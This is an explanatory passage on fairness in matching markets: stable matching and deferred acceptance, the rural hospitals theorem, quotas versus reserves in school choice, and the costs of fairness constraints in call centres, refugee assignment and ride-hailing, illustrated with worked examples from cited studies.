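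The evidence of such preferences comes mainly from language lessons. *Factors driving teacher selection on online language tutoring platforms* (2023) reports a choice experiment with 971 learners of English in Brazil, Italy, Spain and South Korea. Their preference for native speakers was far stronger than their preference for qualified teachers. The experiment measured which teachers the learners said they would choose, and a teacher's first language is only a rough guide to accent. *Discriminated Against or Uniquely Advantaged?* (2025) notes that many studies have documented hiring discrimination against non-native English teachers, online and offline.

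Limited searches found no published audit of how a tutoring platform's matching treats race or sex. The closest comparison is with platforms for odd jobs and freelance work. Northeastern University's *Researchers find racial, gender bias in online freelance marketplaces* describes a study of 3,707 worker profiles on TaskRabbit and 9,788 on Fiverr, which recorded each worker's race, gender, reviews and place in the search results. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, suspects that TaskRabbit's ranking takes into account customers' reviews, which can be biased.

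An outsider could repeat that study on any platform that lists its tutors publicly. If the company assigns tutors privately, testers could pose as parents, send requests that differ only in the child's name, and compare the tutors they get.

A company could also test its own matching by pairing some students at random. Detecting that one group of students does 0.1 standard deviations better with one group of tutors would take about 12,800 students, split evenly among the four combinations of student and tutor groups. If last year's scores explain 64% of the variation in this year's, adjusting for them reduces the number to about 4,600.

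### Pairing by group on purpose

Some people argue that schools should pair pupils with teachers or tutors of their own group because it helps the pupils. The Tennessee results support this best, since Black pupils gained for years and white pupils had no lasting losses. Bleiberg and colleagues add that such pairing is easier with tutors, who need less preparation than teachers and include more new recruits. Gershenson and colleagues estimate that a teaching workforce as diverse as its pupils would need about 250,000 more Black teachers, and that Black women with degrees earn about $4,000 a year more outside teaching.

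Until there are enough Black teachers, matching them with Black pupils would place a heavy burden on the few there are. In the Tennessee experiment, 82% of Black pupils qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches, compared with 38% of white pupils, so Black teachers with mostly Black classes would teach poorer pupils for the same pay. They might also do more unpaid work. Gershenson and colleagues cite interviews with 44 Black teachers from North Carolina's segregated schools, who described visiting parents at home. The experiments tracked pupils, not teachers' hours, so they don't show how heavy this burden would be.

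Asking teachers to agree to their assignments would reduce the burden. In the city that Laverde and colleagues studied, teachers who were relatively good at teaching Black or Hispanic pupils tended to prefer schools with more of these pupils. Ensuring that no teacher ended up worse off reduced the possible gain in mathematics from 0.188 to 0.149 standard deviations, so most of it remained.

The other objection is that same-group pairing separates children. How much separation is needed depends on whether having one Black teacher is enough to benefit a Black pupil. The Tennessee gains came from having at least one in four years, and Gershenson and colleagues cite Penney's 2017 study of the same experiment, which found that additional same-race teachers added little to test scores. In a grade of 100 pupils, 40 of them Black, with five equal classes taught by one Black and four white teachers,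 pairing by race would make the Black teacher's class entirely Black and still leave 20 Black pupils with white teachers that year.

If the school instead drew evenly mixed classes at random each year, 59% of the Black pupils would have a Black teacher at least once in four years. If it also made sure that no pupil had a Black teacher twice, 80% would, without the school considering any pupil's race. For all 40 to have a Black teacher, the school would have to make that teacher's class half Black each year instead of 40% Black.

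The case for pairing also depends on why Black teachers help Black pupils, which Gershenson and colleagues couldn't determine. If Black teachers expect more of these pupils or use methods that suit them better, schools could train other teachers to do the same. If the benefit comes from seeing an educated Black professional every day, training white teachers won't provide it. But as Gershenson and colleagues point out, principals, school counsellors and local business leaders could also be role models, and a school can introduce them to pupils without changing who teaches whom.

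## What stable matching allows and rules out

A call centre can send any caller to any agent, but employers and applicants can turn each other down and make their own arrangements. An assignment may not last if an employer and an applicant would both leave their assigned partners for each other. Economists call these two a blocking pair, and call an assignment stable if it has no blocking pair and nobody would rather be unmatched. Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, proved that two groups who rank each other always have at least one stable assignment, and gave a procedure for finding one. Stability is defined using people's rankings as they are, including rankings based on prejudice.

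### Deferred acceptance by hand

Suppose employers X and Y have one job each, and three people want the jobs. X ranks the applicants in the order a, b, c, and Y ranks them b, a, c. Applicant a prefers Y, while b and c prefer X. Everyone prefers any match to none.

Gale and Shapley's procedure, called deferred acceptance, runs in rounds. Each applicant applies to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally holds the applicant it likes best so far and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and an employer can drop the applicant it is holding for one it prefers. When the rejected applicants have nowhere left to apply, each employer hires the person it is holding.

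In the first round, a applies to Y, and b and c apply to X. X holds b and rejects c. Then c applies to Y, which prefers a and rejects c. Since c has nowhere left to apply, X hires b and Y hires a. There is no blocking pair, because any applicant who prefers another employer has already applied there and lost the place to someone that employer ranks higher.

If the employers make the offers instead, X offers its job to a, and Y offers its job to b. Each applicant has only one offer and accepts it. This assignment is also stable, since both employers have their first choice.

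| X hires | Y hires | Left out | Blocking pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | a | c | None |
| a | b | c | None |
| c | a | b | b and X |
| c | b | a | a and X |
| a | c | b | b and Y |
| b | c | a | a and Y |

Applicants a and b both get their first choice when applicants propose and their second when employers propose. The opposite is true for the employers. Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, a review of research on the procedure, explains that this conflict is general. If nobody's ranking contains ties, one of the stable assignments is the best for every applicant and the worst for every employer, and another is the reverse. The system's designer favours one side by choosing who proposes.

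Even the stable assignment that applicants like best can be worse for them than an unstable one. One of Roth's examples has three applicants, two of whom each hold the job the other wants most. If they swapped, both would have their first choice, and the third applicant would keep the same job. But one of the two employers would prefer the third applicant to its new employee, and the third applicant would rather work for that employer, so the two of them would block the swap.

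### The applicant whom every stable assignment leaves out

In the example with X and Y, both stable assignments leave c without a job, and c cannot change this by writing something different on the application form. If either employer hired c, a or b would have no job. Both employers rank a and b above c, so the jobless applicant and the employer that hired c would form a blocking pair.

Likewise, in any market of this kind without ties, the same people are left without a partner in every stable assignment. Roth credits this result to McVitie and Wilson (1970). It is the simplest form of the rural hospitals theorem, named after rural American hospitals that struggled to fill their posts for new doctors.

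The proof compares the stable assignment that is best for applicants with the one that is best for employers. No applicant does worse in the applicants' best assignment, so everyone who has a job in the employers' best also has one there. The applicants' best therefore fills at least as many jobs. Likewise, every employer that fills its job in the applicants' best assignment also fills it in the employers' best, so the employers' best fills at least as many. This means the two fill the same number of jobs, and the same people have jobs in both. Every other stable assignment lies between these two, so it leaves out the same people.

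Suppose that c is as good as a and b, but both employers rank c last because of c's race. A regulator can't help c by ordering a different stable assignment. In a larger market, the same is true of every member of a group who is left without a job by biased rankings. To get c a job, someone has to change the rankings, create another job, or stop letting a or b undo an assignment that includes c.

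The theorem depends on strict rankings. If X and Y considered all three applicants equally good and ranked them with one shared lottery, each applicant would have a two-in-three chance of a job. Software that scores people to four decimal places almost never produces a tie, so it turns differences that may be pure noise into a strict ranking, which determines who is left out.

### Why honesty can't be safe for everyone

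Deferred acceptance needs everyone's true rankings, but some people can gain by lying. For example, X and Y can each take one applicant, and applicant a applies first to Y while applicant b applies first to X. X ends up with b, although it prefers a. If X instead pretends that b is unacceptable and rejects b, b applies to Y. Y prefers b and drops a, who then applies to X, so X gets its first choice.

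When the employers make the offers, a can do the same thing by refusing X. X then offers its job to b, who drops Y for X, and Y makes an offer to a. Any stable method has to choose one of the two stable assignments, and whichever it chooses, someone can get the other by lying. Roth used an example like this in 1982 to prove that every stable method sometimes lets someone gain by lying. But when applicants do the applying, they can never gain by misreporting their preferences.

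Employers' incentive to lie makes discrimination harder to prove. If X strikes b off its list and b is the only Black applicant, an investigator can't tell from the list whether X is prejudiced or is trying to get a. A prejudiced employer could claim it was only trying to get a. That excuse is weaker in a large market. *School Choice with Controlled Choice Constraints* (Ehlers, Hafalir and colleagues, 2011) cites a 2009 result by Kojima and Pathak that, under certain conditions, the share of participants who can gain by lying approaches zero as the market grows.

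### Fair rankings with an unfair result

Deferred acceptance can treat equally qualified people differently even if every employer treats them alike. *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings* (Karni, Rothblum and Yona, 2021) gives an example with three doctors, here called Ines, Ivo and Jun, and three hospitals with one post each. Ines and Ivo are equally qualified, so each hospital tosses a coin to decide which of them to rank higher.

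| Doctor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Ranked above the other two by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | A | B | C | No hospital |
| Ivo | A | C | B | No hospital |
| Jun | C | A | B | A and B (C ranks Jun last) |

Ines and Ivo both apply to A, and Jun applies to C. If Ivo wins A's coin toss, A holds him, Ines goes to B, and Jun stays at C. If Ines wins, A holds her and Ivo applies to C, which drops Jun for him. Jun then applies to A, which drops Ines, and she goes to B in this case too. Ivo gets A half the time and Ines never does, although it is the first choice of both and every hospital gave them the same chance.

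Karni and colleagues want an assignment in which no doctor prefers the prospects of an equally qualified doctor. They adapt deferred acceptance so that doctors apply with shares of probability, and a hospital has to treat the shares of equally qualified applicants alike. In the example, A starts by giving Ines and Ivo a half each. Ivo applies to C with his other half, displacing half of Jun's share there. Jun applies to A with that half, which cuts Ines and Ivo to a quarter each. Their shares of A keep halving, and the process approaches an outcome in which Ines is certain to get B, Ivo C and Jun A. Because the shares never reach zero, the algorithm stops when the remainder is small enough, so its guarantees are approximate.

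Ines no longer has a reason to envy Ivo, but she is no better off. She still gets B, as she always did, while Ivo and Jun have each lost an even chance of their first choice. No stable assignment in this example puts Ines at A, so the only way to combine stability with fairness is to keep Ivo out of A as well.

The positive result needs two strong assumptions. Any two doctors must be either interchangeable or not comparable, and hospitals must be indifferent between interchangeable doctors. If either assumption fails, Karni and colleagues prove that no algorithm in a broad class can guarantee both fairness and stability, even if stability is defined so that hospitals can object only when they have a fair alternative. The class covers methods, including deferred acceptance, in which applicants or hospitals propose in rounds and rejections are final.

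Their example of unfair rankings has two interchangeable pairs of doctors, Ada and Ben, and Kim and Lou. A hospital ranks them Ben, Kim, Ada, Lou. If all four want this hospital most, its best fair option is to give Ada and Ben an even chance each. If Ben and Lou have places they like better, it should take Kim. If only Ada and Kim apply in the first round, the hospital has to turn one of them down before it knows whether Ben will apply, and whatever it does will be wrong in one of the two cases. The proof covers methods that work in rounds like this, so it doesn't rule out a method that looks at everyone's rankings at once.

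### Biased scores at two employers

Kumar and Vishnoi (2025), in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, show that a second employer with its own way of judging people can make things worse for applicants whom the first one underrates.

In one model, two institutions choose from two groups of equal size and ability. Everyone prefers the first institution. It scores people on one attribute, and the second scores them on a weighted average of that attribute and another. Both institutions multiply the disadvantaged group's scores by a bias factor β. In a worked case, each institution has places for a tenth of all candidates and β is 0.85, so the disadvantaged group's scores are cut by 15%.

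With ability spread evenly between 0 and 1, and places at each institution for a share c of one group, the first institution's pass mark is

pass mark = (2 − c) / (1 + 1/β)

Here c is 0.2, because a tenth of all candidates is a fifth of one group. The pass mark is 0.827, which 17.3% of the advantaged group reach. A disadvantaged candidate needs a true score of 0.827 / 0.85, or 0.973, and only 2.7% of that group score that high.

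| Share of the group with a place | Both use the same score | The second gives the shared attribute 40% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 26.5% | 30.1% |
| Disadvantaged group | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Second row divided by first | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Without bias, 20% of each group would get a place. When both institutions use the same score, the first takes the advantaged candidates with the highest marks, and the second chooses from the next band down, which includes many disadvantaged candidates whose marks the bias has lowered. The second institution then takes 10.8% of the disadvantaged group and 9.2% of the advantaged one. When it relies mostly on another attribute, it can choose from many advantaged candidates who do well on that attribute, and the bias counts against the disadvantaged group again. It then takes 7.2% of the disadvantaged group and 12.8% of the advantaged one.

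This pattern holds for moderate bias. If the bias is so strong that the first institution takes nobody from the disadvantaged group, greater agreement between the two institutions can reduce that group's share.

Kumar and Vishnoi compare two remedies, each of which brings the ratio in the last row to 80% of what it would be if both institutions used the same score. One raises the weight on the shared attribute from 40% to 64%, and the other cuts the loss of marks from 15% to about 9%. The second has to reach a higher ratio, because less bias also raises the ratio that full agreement would give. Under the first remedy, 11.6% of the disadvantaged group get places, compared with 14.2% under the second.

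They also suggest estimating the bias from the first institution's pass mark, but this works only if both groups have the same spread of ability. An employer accused of bias would dispute that assumption, and the pass mark can't show whether it is true.

Reserving each institution's places in proportion to the size of the groups gives both groups equal shares, no matter how strong the bias is or how much the two scores differ. This works because the bias lowers every score in a group by the same proportion, so the order within each group stays correct.

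### Quotas that backfire

School districts have long used rules of this kind to mix pupils, and some of the rules have harmed the children they were meant to help. Kojima (2012), in *School choice*, proved that in some markets a policy favouring minority students makes all of them worse off, whichever stable method the district uses. The same can happen under top trading cycles, a rival method that lets students trade their priorities at different schools.

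A quota that caps the number of majority pupils can leave minority pupils worse off. Suppose school P has two places and school Q has one. Mia and Max belong to the majority and want P. Noor, the only minority pupil, wants Q. P ranks them Mia, Max, Noor, and Q ranks them Max, Noor, Mia. Without a quota, all three get their first choice. If P may admit only one majority pupil, it rejects Max, who applies to Q and takes Noor's place. Noor then goes to P, so she and Max both end up at their second choice.

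Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim (2013), in *Effective affirmative action in school choice*, found in simulations that such harm isn't a rare exception. In some instances, quotas left 25% of minority students and 55% of majority students worse off. A cap can also leave empty places that pupils want, and a parent in Louisville, Kentucky, sued the school district over this.

Their alternative is a reserve, which gives minority students priority for a set number of places but lets others have the places that no minority student wants. If P reserves one of its two places, Noor doesn't apply for it, Max takes it, and everyone keeps their first choice. Hafalir and colleagues prove that for every stable assignment under a quota, the corresponding reserve has a stable assignment that no student likes less. When students do the applying, a reserve also never makes every minority student worse off. Liu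 (2021), in *On the Equivalence of Two Competing Affirmative Actions in School Choice*, shows that quotas and reserves give the same result if there is enough competition for places or enough schools.

Reserves can still hurt individual minority students. In an example from Hafalir and colleagues, three schools have one place each, and all rank one majority student above two minority students. When one school reserves its place for minority students, the majority student who would have had it loses it to one of them and displaces the other at a second school. The displaced student then takes the reserved place from the minority student who held it, dropping from first to second choice. The other minority student ends up at the same school as without the reserve.

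If all three schools had reserved their places, both minority pupils would have got their first choice and the majority pupil would have got their last. Hafalir and colleagues prove that no minority student is worse off if every school reserves at least as many places as it would have given to minority students anyway. They recommend estimating that number from past years, because students might manipulate a trial run. In their simulations, even without this precaution, about 50 times as many minority students gained from reserves as lost.

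A reserve changes which pairs count as blocking. If X reserves its job for c's group in the three-applicant example, X hires c, Y hires b, and a is left out. X and a would still prefer each other, but the rule no longer lets them pair up. A reserve can therefore help c where choosing another stable assignment can't, though with only two jobs, another applicant has to lose one.

### Targets instead of limits

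Many districts set both a minimum and a maximum for each group. Jefferson County, Kentucky, required elementary schools to take between 15% and 50% of their pupils from a particular area. A maximum alone does little to mix pupils. Ehlers and colleagues point out that a school with 100 places and a limit of 50 white pupils can meet the limit by admitting 50 white pupils and nobody else.

If a school's minimum and maximum for each group are rigid, there may be no assignment that respects them, wastes no places and is free of justified envy. A pupil's envy is justified if a school they prefer has admitted someone with lower priority. Ehlers and colleagues instead treat the limits as targets that change a school's priorities. A school gives first priority to pupils from groups below their minimum, then to those from groups between the minimum and the maximum, and last to those from groups above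 the maximum. A school can miss a target if pupils' choices make it unreachable. With these flexible targets, a stable assignment always exists, and pupils can safely report their true preferences.

Ehlers and colleagues say their results apply equally to job markets, where the aim might be to keep employers from hiring only men or only women. An employer in such a system would give women priority until it reached its target, but wouldn't have to leave a job empty if too few women applied.

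Field evidence from school choice programmes suggests that reserves reduce segregation and give more students their first choice, but leave more students without a place (Escobar and Huerta 2021, *School choice and segregation*). These results matched the predictions of the paper's model.

### Editing scores before the match

A platform could instead leave the matching rule alone and correct the scores that go into it. Small corrections may have no effect, or the wrong one. Suppose a correction moves c above b in X's ranking, so that X now ranks a, c, b. X then holds c and rejects b. Applicant b goes to Y and displaces a, who goes to X and displaces c. The correction leaves c without a job and moves a and b to their second choices.

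Moving c up to second place at Y as well makes no difference. Each employer's first choice is still someone other than c, and the assignment that gives both employers their first choice is stable. By the rural hospitals theorem, c is then left out of every stable assignment. An auditor would see c's average rank rise from third to second at both employers, but c would still have no job.

Singh and Prasad (2026), in *When Is a Cheap Fairness Edit Safe?*, study such corrections for models that turn each applicant into a list of numbers. Their edit measures how the two groups' average lists differ, then shrinks every applicant's numbers along that difference before scoring. It takes about a millisecond and requires no retraining. They prove a limit on how much the edit can reduce total match quality, but only for markets where every employer ranks applicants in the same order, both before and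 after the edit.

They also built a test to run before using the edit. It runs deferred acceptance with several strengths of the edit. An edit passes if it closes at least 40% of the gap between the groups' average job quality and keeps at least 90% of the benefit of matching over random assignment. The test returns "out of scope" if employers disagree too much about who is better.

The test gave the expected result on all 30 artificial markets held back for checking. Singh and Prasad then tried it on law school records, Brazilian national exam results and ratings from a speed-dating experiment. A simple statistical model was within the test's scope in 90% to 100% of runs, but two neural networks trained on the same data were out of scope every time. Many modern recommenders are neural networks, so the test may give their operators no answer. Even the simple model never met the conditions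 of the proof on real data, and none of its law school runs passed.

A model can still contain information about people's groups after a pass. In artificial markets that passed, a basic classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly from the edited numbers.

### Where people can leave

The theorems apply most directly to clearing houses, which collect everyone's rankings and announce all the matches at once. Most American doctors have gotten their first jobs through one since the early 1950s, and Roth reports that New York's high schools and Boston's public schools now use deferred acceptance too. If such a system leaves the same group out every year, the operators' choice among stable assignments can't be the cause.

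A call centre can ignore stability because a caller and an agent who would both rather have each other have no way of finding out, and a caller who rings again gets another agent chosen by the same software. The company can therefore use the assignment with the highest total score even if it has many blocking pairs. It could also give every group an equal share of the strong agents, and no caller or agent could undo that. A call centre therefore can't use the theorems about who must be left out to excuse poor service to one group.

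Ride-hailing software can keep some unstable assignments in place. In Uber's example, two riders each wait four minutes, instead of one waiting two and the other nine. If drivers prefer short pickups, this leaves a blocking pair, because one rider is two minutes from a car that the software has sent four minutes away to the other rider. The assignment survives because neither that rider nor the driver knows this. But riders can cancel and drivers can decline, so the software has to offer each of them something better than they would expect from trying again. A driver who doesn't want Black passengers can keep declining until the software sends someone else. Limited searches found no study of how often ride-hailing assignments leave blocking pairs.

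On a job platform, a worker and an employer can block an assignment only if they know about each other. If the software never shows an engineering job to a qualified woman, she and the employer may be a blocking pair without either knowing. If she had listed the employer in a clearing house, her application would have reached it.

Tutoring platforms face the opposite problem, because the tutor and the family meet. A family that likes its tutor can arrange private lessons and stop paying the platform. If a platform ignored families' prejudices when assigning tutors, some families might leave for a platform that didn't. Each platform therefore has a commercial reason to follow families' preferences, so a rule that binds every platform is more useful than one company acting alone.

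## Adding fairness constraints to the assignment, and what they cost

A call centre or ride-hailing company that chooses every pair itself can limit its search to assignments that meet a fairness condition, such as equal access to the best agents. The condition usually lowers the total score. The price of fairness is the share of the best total that the company gives up:

price of fairness = (best total − best total under the condition) / best total

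### A minimum share of strong agents

In the earlier example, strong agents sell to 30% of A callers and 20% of B callers, and weak agents sell to 20% and 15%. The highest-scoring assignment gives group A all the strong agents. Suppose the company requires that a share f of B callers get strong agents. Each time a strong agent takes a B caller instead of an A caller, the chance of a sale falls ten points for the A caller and rises five points for the B caller, so sales per 100 calls are 22.5 − 2.5f.

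| B callers with strong agents | A callers who buy | B callers who buy | Sales per 100 calls | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15% | 22.5 | 0 |
| 25% | 27.5% | 16.25% | 21.9 | 2.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 17.5% | 21.25 | 5.6% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20 | 11.1% |

Requiring equal access to strong agents reduces sales by 5.6%, to 21.25. Random pairing produces the same number of sales, so the requirement eliminates the software's entire gain.

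The loss is this complete only because all the callers in a group are alike. Suppose instead that a strong agent adds 12 points with half of the A callers and 8 with the rest, and 7 points with half of the B callers and 3 with the rest. The group averages are still ten and five, and the best assignment still gives group A all the strong agents. But the company can now meet the 50% condition by choosing the callers in each group who gain most. It then makes 22.25 sales, 1.1% fewer than under the best assignment, and keeps four-fifths of the software's gain. Giving group B all the strong agents would still bring sales down to 20, so the second half of the shift from A to B loses nine times as many sales as the first.

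The loss in total match value from a fairness constraint depends on how much the groups differ in ways that affect the match. In kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) proves an upper limit on this loss, called the price of fairness, in large pools. The limit is zero if every group has the same mix of blood types.

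Refugee agencies face a problem much like the call centre's. They assign people to towns with limited places, and some use software that predicts each person's chance of finding work in each town. Freund, Lykouris and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment*, measured how fairness rules affect overall employment, using 2016 records of 1,175 refugees in the United States and 1,543 asylum seekers in the Netherlands. They grouped people by country of origin, age or education, and tried three rules. The first required every group to do at least as well as under random assignment. The second required every group to do as well as it could with a proportional share of the places in each town. The third made the worst-off group's average chance of finding work as high as possible.

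With all arrivals known in advance, the fair assignment achieved at least 99% of the best possible employment in eight of nine tests and 97% in the other. Agencies have to place people as they arrive, and fair methods that did so achieved 95% to 99%, compared with 98% or 99% for a similar method without a fairness rule. Random assignment would have achieved only 46% in the Netherlands and 67% in the United States, so the fairness rules preserved most of the software's gain over random assignment.

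Freund and colleagues explain that many people have nearly the same prospects. If one person has a 70% chance of work in one town and 40% in another, and someone from a different group has 68% and 39%, swapping them lowers the expected number of jobs by 0.01. These results count predicted jobs and assume that the predictions are accurate.

Their method gives each town a price, μ, that reflects the demand for its places. Each person goes to the town j with the highest value of

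(1 + λ) · w(j) − μ(j)

where w(j) is the person's chance of work there, and λ is a boost for groups that would otherwise fall below their minimum. In the first call-centre example, group B would need λ = 1, which doubles its scores and makes a strong agent worth ten points to either group. The software could then split the strong agents evenly. When callers within a group differ, a boost of 15% is enough, because it lifts the 7-point callers just above the 8-point ones.

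The boost works poorly for tiny groups, and some countries of origin had only one refugee. Freund and colleagues' second method therefore reserves some places in every town and gives small groups their best option when they risk missing the minimum. It lowers employment by up to one more percentage point.

Fairness conditions can also affect how many people get served. *The Price of Fairness in Bipartite Matching* (Castera, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2024) defines a group's entitlement as the number of its members who could be matched if no other group were competing. It calls an assignment fair if every group gets the same fraction of its entitlement. With two groups, requiring fairness never reduces the number of people matched. Among the largest assignments, one gives the first group its full entitlement and another does the same for the second group. Moving from one to the other shifts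 places between the groups one for one, so at some point the fractions are equal. The proof allows fractional matches, which can represent averages over many calls.

With three groups, the same rule can leave people unserved for no benefit. Suppose 100 English-speaking callers can use 100 agents who speak only English, while ten French speakers and ten Portuguese speakers share ten agents who speak both languages. French and Portuguese speakers can each get half their entitlement, so the rule lets the centre serve only half of the English speakers. It serves 60 callers instead of 110 and leaves 50 agents idle. Castera and colleagues prove that with K groups the best total can be up to K − 1 times the total under the rule. They also show that a company can avoid the loss by helping the worst-off group as much as possible, then the next, and so on. In the example, this serves five French speakers,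 five Portuguese speakers and all 100 English speakers.

### Adding randomness

In the example where same-group pairs sell one point more, the software separates the groups completely because it always picks the best assignment. It could instead choose at random, with better pairs more likely. A standard way to do this weights each pair by exp(score/e), where e is a number often called the temperature. When e is close to zero, the software almost always makes the best assignment, and when e is large it pairs people almost at random. The share of same-group pairs is

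1 / (1 + exp(−0.01/e))

If e = 0.01, 73% of pairs are same-group and the company makes 20.73 sales per 100 calls, 1.3% below the best total. If e = 0.05, 55% of pairs are same-group and sales are 2.1% below the best total. Without randomness, a same-group advantage of 0.001 percentage points would separate the groups completely, but when e = 0.01 it raises the same-group share by only 0.025 points.

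Randomness helps the B callers much less in the strong-agent example, because more sales depend on who gets the strong agents. With e = 0.01, 92% of A callers and 8% of B callers get a strong agent. With e = 0.05, which nearly removes the separation in the other example, the figures are 62% and 38%, a gap of 24 points.

*Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints* (Bleistein, Dagréou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets a planner directly set the share of matches between each pair of groups. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest total cost, and here matches take the place of shipments. In one example, a city sends children to nearby schools, and privileged children live near the elite ones. The planner wants about 60% of underprivileged children to attend elite schools.

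The usual algorithm, named after Richard Sinkhorn, starts with a table of weights for every possible pair. It rescales the rows so that every child has one place in total, then the columns so that every school gets its share of children, and repeats until both hold. Bleistein and colleagues add a third rescaling to each round so that every combination of groups gets the share the planner set.

Meeting the target exactly can greatly increase the cost, here travel distance, so the researchers also tested a method that only penalises the squared distance from the target. On artificial school data and on a dating-app dataset adjusted to match American demographics, small moves towards the target added little to the cost and the last ones added the most. Raising the temperature alone could not reach the school target, because half of the schools were elite and even a pure lottery would send only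 about half of the underprivileged children to them.

Bleistein and colleagues call the choice of target a political, philosophical and ethical decision. Their experiments show the general form of the trade-off, but because they use artificial data, they can't show how large it would be in a real call centre.

### A guarantee for each person

A group can get its share of strong agents while some of its members never get one. In the example with differing callers, giving group B strong agents on half of its calls causes the smallest loss when the same 7-point callers get them every time, so the 3-point callers always get weak agents.

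Panda, Louis and Nimbhorkar (2024), in *Individual Fairness under Varied Notions of Group Fairness in Bipartite Matching*, combine group limits with a minimum chance for each person. Suppose two A callers and two B callers compete for two strong agents, and the company wants each group to get exactly one. Drawing two of the four callers at random would give both agents to the same group a third of the time. The company can instead split the callers into two pairs, each with one A and one B, and toss a coin to decide which pair gets the strong agents. Every caller then has a 50% chance of getting a strong agent, and each group always gets one.

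Panda and colleagues' algorithm does this for larger problems. It first finds the best assignment in fractions, such as half of a strong agent for each of two callers. It then splits this into complete assignments that each respect the group limits, and draws one at random with probabilities that match the fractions. If everyone belongs to exactly one group, the algorithm either meets all the conditions exactly or reports that they can't all be met.

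When people belong to several groups, such as a race and a sex, even finding the largest assignment within the group limits is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. One of Panda and colleagues' faster methods guarantees at least 1/(2g) of the best average number of matches, where g is the largest number of groups that any one agent could draw from. With two races and two sexes, g is 4, so the guarantee is an eighth, and a promised 40% chance could shrink to 5%. Real assignments may do far better than these worst cases. A company could treat each combination of race and sex as a separate group and use the exact method, but it would then have to set limits for each combination instead of for women as a whole.

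In *Proportionally Fair Matching with Multiple Groups*, Bandyapadhyay, Fomin and colleagues (2023) limit the share of each kind of pair. With two races there are four kinds, and requiring each to make up between 20% and 30% of all pairs would prevent separation by race. For four kinds, their algorithm guarantees at least a sixteenth of the largest possible number of pairs. It may break the limits slightly, by a factor of at most 1.01 if the largest assignment has 1,600 pairs, and it guarantees nothing to individuals. The problem is hard because some pairs are impossible, for example when the agent and caller share no language. The limits are much easier to meet in a centre where any agent can take any call.

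### Evening out over many matches

A driver who gets a bad trip now can get a better one later. Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019), in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, used this to spread income more evenly. Their data covered 1,462 drivers and 231,268 trips over a month in 2016 at a taxi company in a large Asian city. The company always sent the nearest free taxi. The lower-earning half of the drivers got 28% of the income, and the lowest tenth earned almost nothing.

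The researchers replayed the month under other rules. They measured income as the distance driven with a passenger minus the distance driven to the pickup. One rule let the driver who had earned least so far choose first. Others used an optimiser to minimise

λ · (inequality among drivers) + (1 − λ) · (inequality among passengers' waits)

In the table, spread is the standard deviation of drivers' income as a percentage of the average, converted from the researchers' inequality index. Changes are relative to sending the nearest taxi.

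| Rule | Distance to pickup | Drivers' total income | Spread of monthly income | Spread of hourly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest taxi | 1.6 km on average | Baseline | 52% | 41% |
| Lowest earner chooses first | +190% | −41% | 3% | 36% |
| Optimiser, drivers' monthly income only | −1% | +0.3% | 49% | 39% |
| Optimiser, equal weight to drivers and passengers | −4% | +1% | 52% | 40% |
| Optimiser, drivers' hourly income only | +13% | −3% | 86% | 95% |

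Letting the lowest earner choose first made monthly incomes almost equal but reduced drivers' total income by 41%. Passengers' trips added up to the same distance under every rule, so the lost income came from extra unpaid driving to pickups. Drivers who worked longer also earned less per hour, because the rule ignored hours worked.

The optimiser reduced inequality slightly, apparently without a trade-off, since pickups also became shorter. Sühr and colleagues attribute the shorter pickups to drivers happening to end up closer to later customers in these data, and warn that this might not happen elsewhere. They also assumed that every ride takes the same time and that nobody declines a trip.

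When the optimiser aimed only for equal hourly incomes, newcomers got the trips and experienced drivers got almost nothing. This happened because it compared each driver with the highest hourly income anyone had reached, including drivers who had since gone offline. One more trip raises a newcomer's hourly average far more than that of someone who has worked for weeks, so the optimiser favoured newcomers. Sühr and colleagues suggest comparing drivers only with others who are currently free.

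Later researchers have measured fairness over different periods and used other methods. *Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform* (2024) minimises the variance of drivers' weekly totals, because drivers care more about their weekly earnings than their daily ones. By this measure, a driver who chose to work ten hours looks badly treated next to one who worked forty. *Fair and Efficient Ridesharing* (2024) uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a policy for drivers that balances fair earnings against efficiency. *LLM-ODDR* (2025) uses a language model to assign the trips. The prompt includes each driver's earnings, completed orders and idle time, and the model favours drivers who have earned less.

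### Conditions that conflict

Meeting one fairness condition can leave another unmet or move the assignment further from it. In the strong-agent example, when both groups have equal access to strong agents, 25% of A callers and 17.5% of B callers buy. Equalizing those rates requires giving group B all the strong agents, so that 20% of each group buys. An auditor who compared only sales rates would approve this assignment, although it completely separates the groups by agent quality and produces fewer sales than random pairing.

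A limit on separation by race addresses a different problem. In the example where same-group pairs have a sales rate one percentage point higher, limiting those pairs to the 50% expected by chance reduces total sales by 2.4% and lowers both groups' rates by half a point. This limit would not help the B callers in the strong-agent example, because the weak agents they get are of every race.

Fairness to callers can also be unfair to agents. In the patent example, the only French-speaking agent had to take three times as many calls as each colleague so that French-speaking callers got enough service. At the travel agency, where agents sold half as often under women's names, giving everyone the same number of customers would leave women on commission with half the men's pay. To earn the same, the women would have to handle twice as many chats.

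Requiring a set share from each group can conflict with treating equally qualified people alike. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, describe selecting people from two groups with the same spread of ability, one five times as large as the other. If half of those chosen must come from the smaller group, and there are twice as many places as people in that group, everyone in it gets a place. Only one in five people in the larger group does, so some are turned away while equally able people in the smaller group get in.

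### Fair parts that make an unfair whole

In the strong-agent example, a model can predict both groups' sales perfectly and still lead to an assignment that gives group B only weak agents. The pair scores are fair, and the harm comes from the competition for agents. More generally, suppose a decision counts as fair on its own if it gives similar chances to people who are similar for its purpose. Dwork and Ilvento prove that when two such decisions compete for the same people, the combination can be unfair, whatever rule chooses between them.

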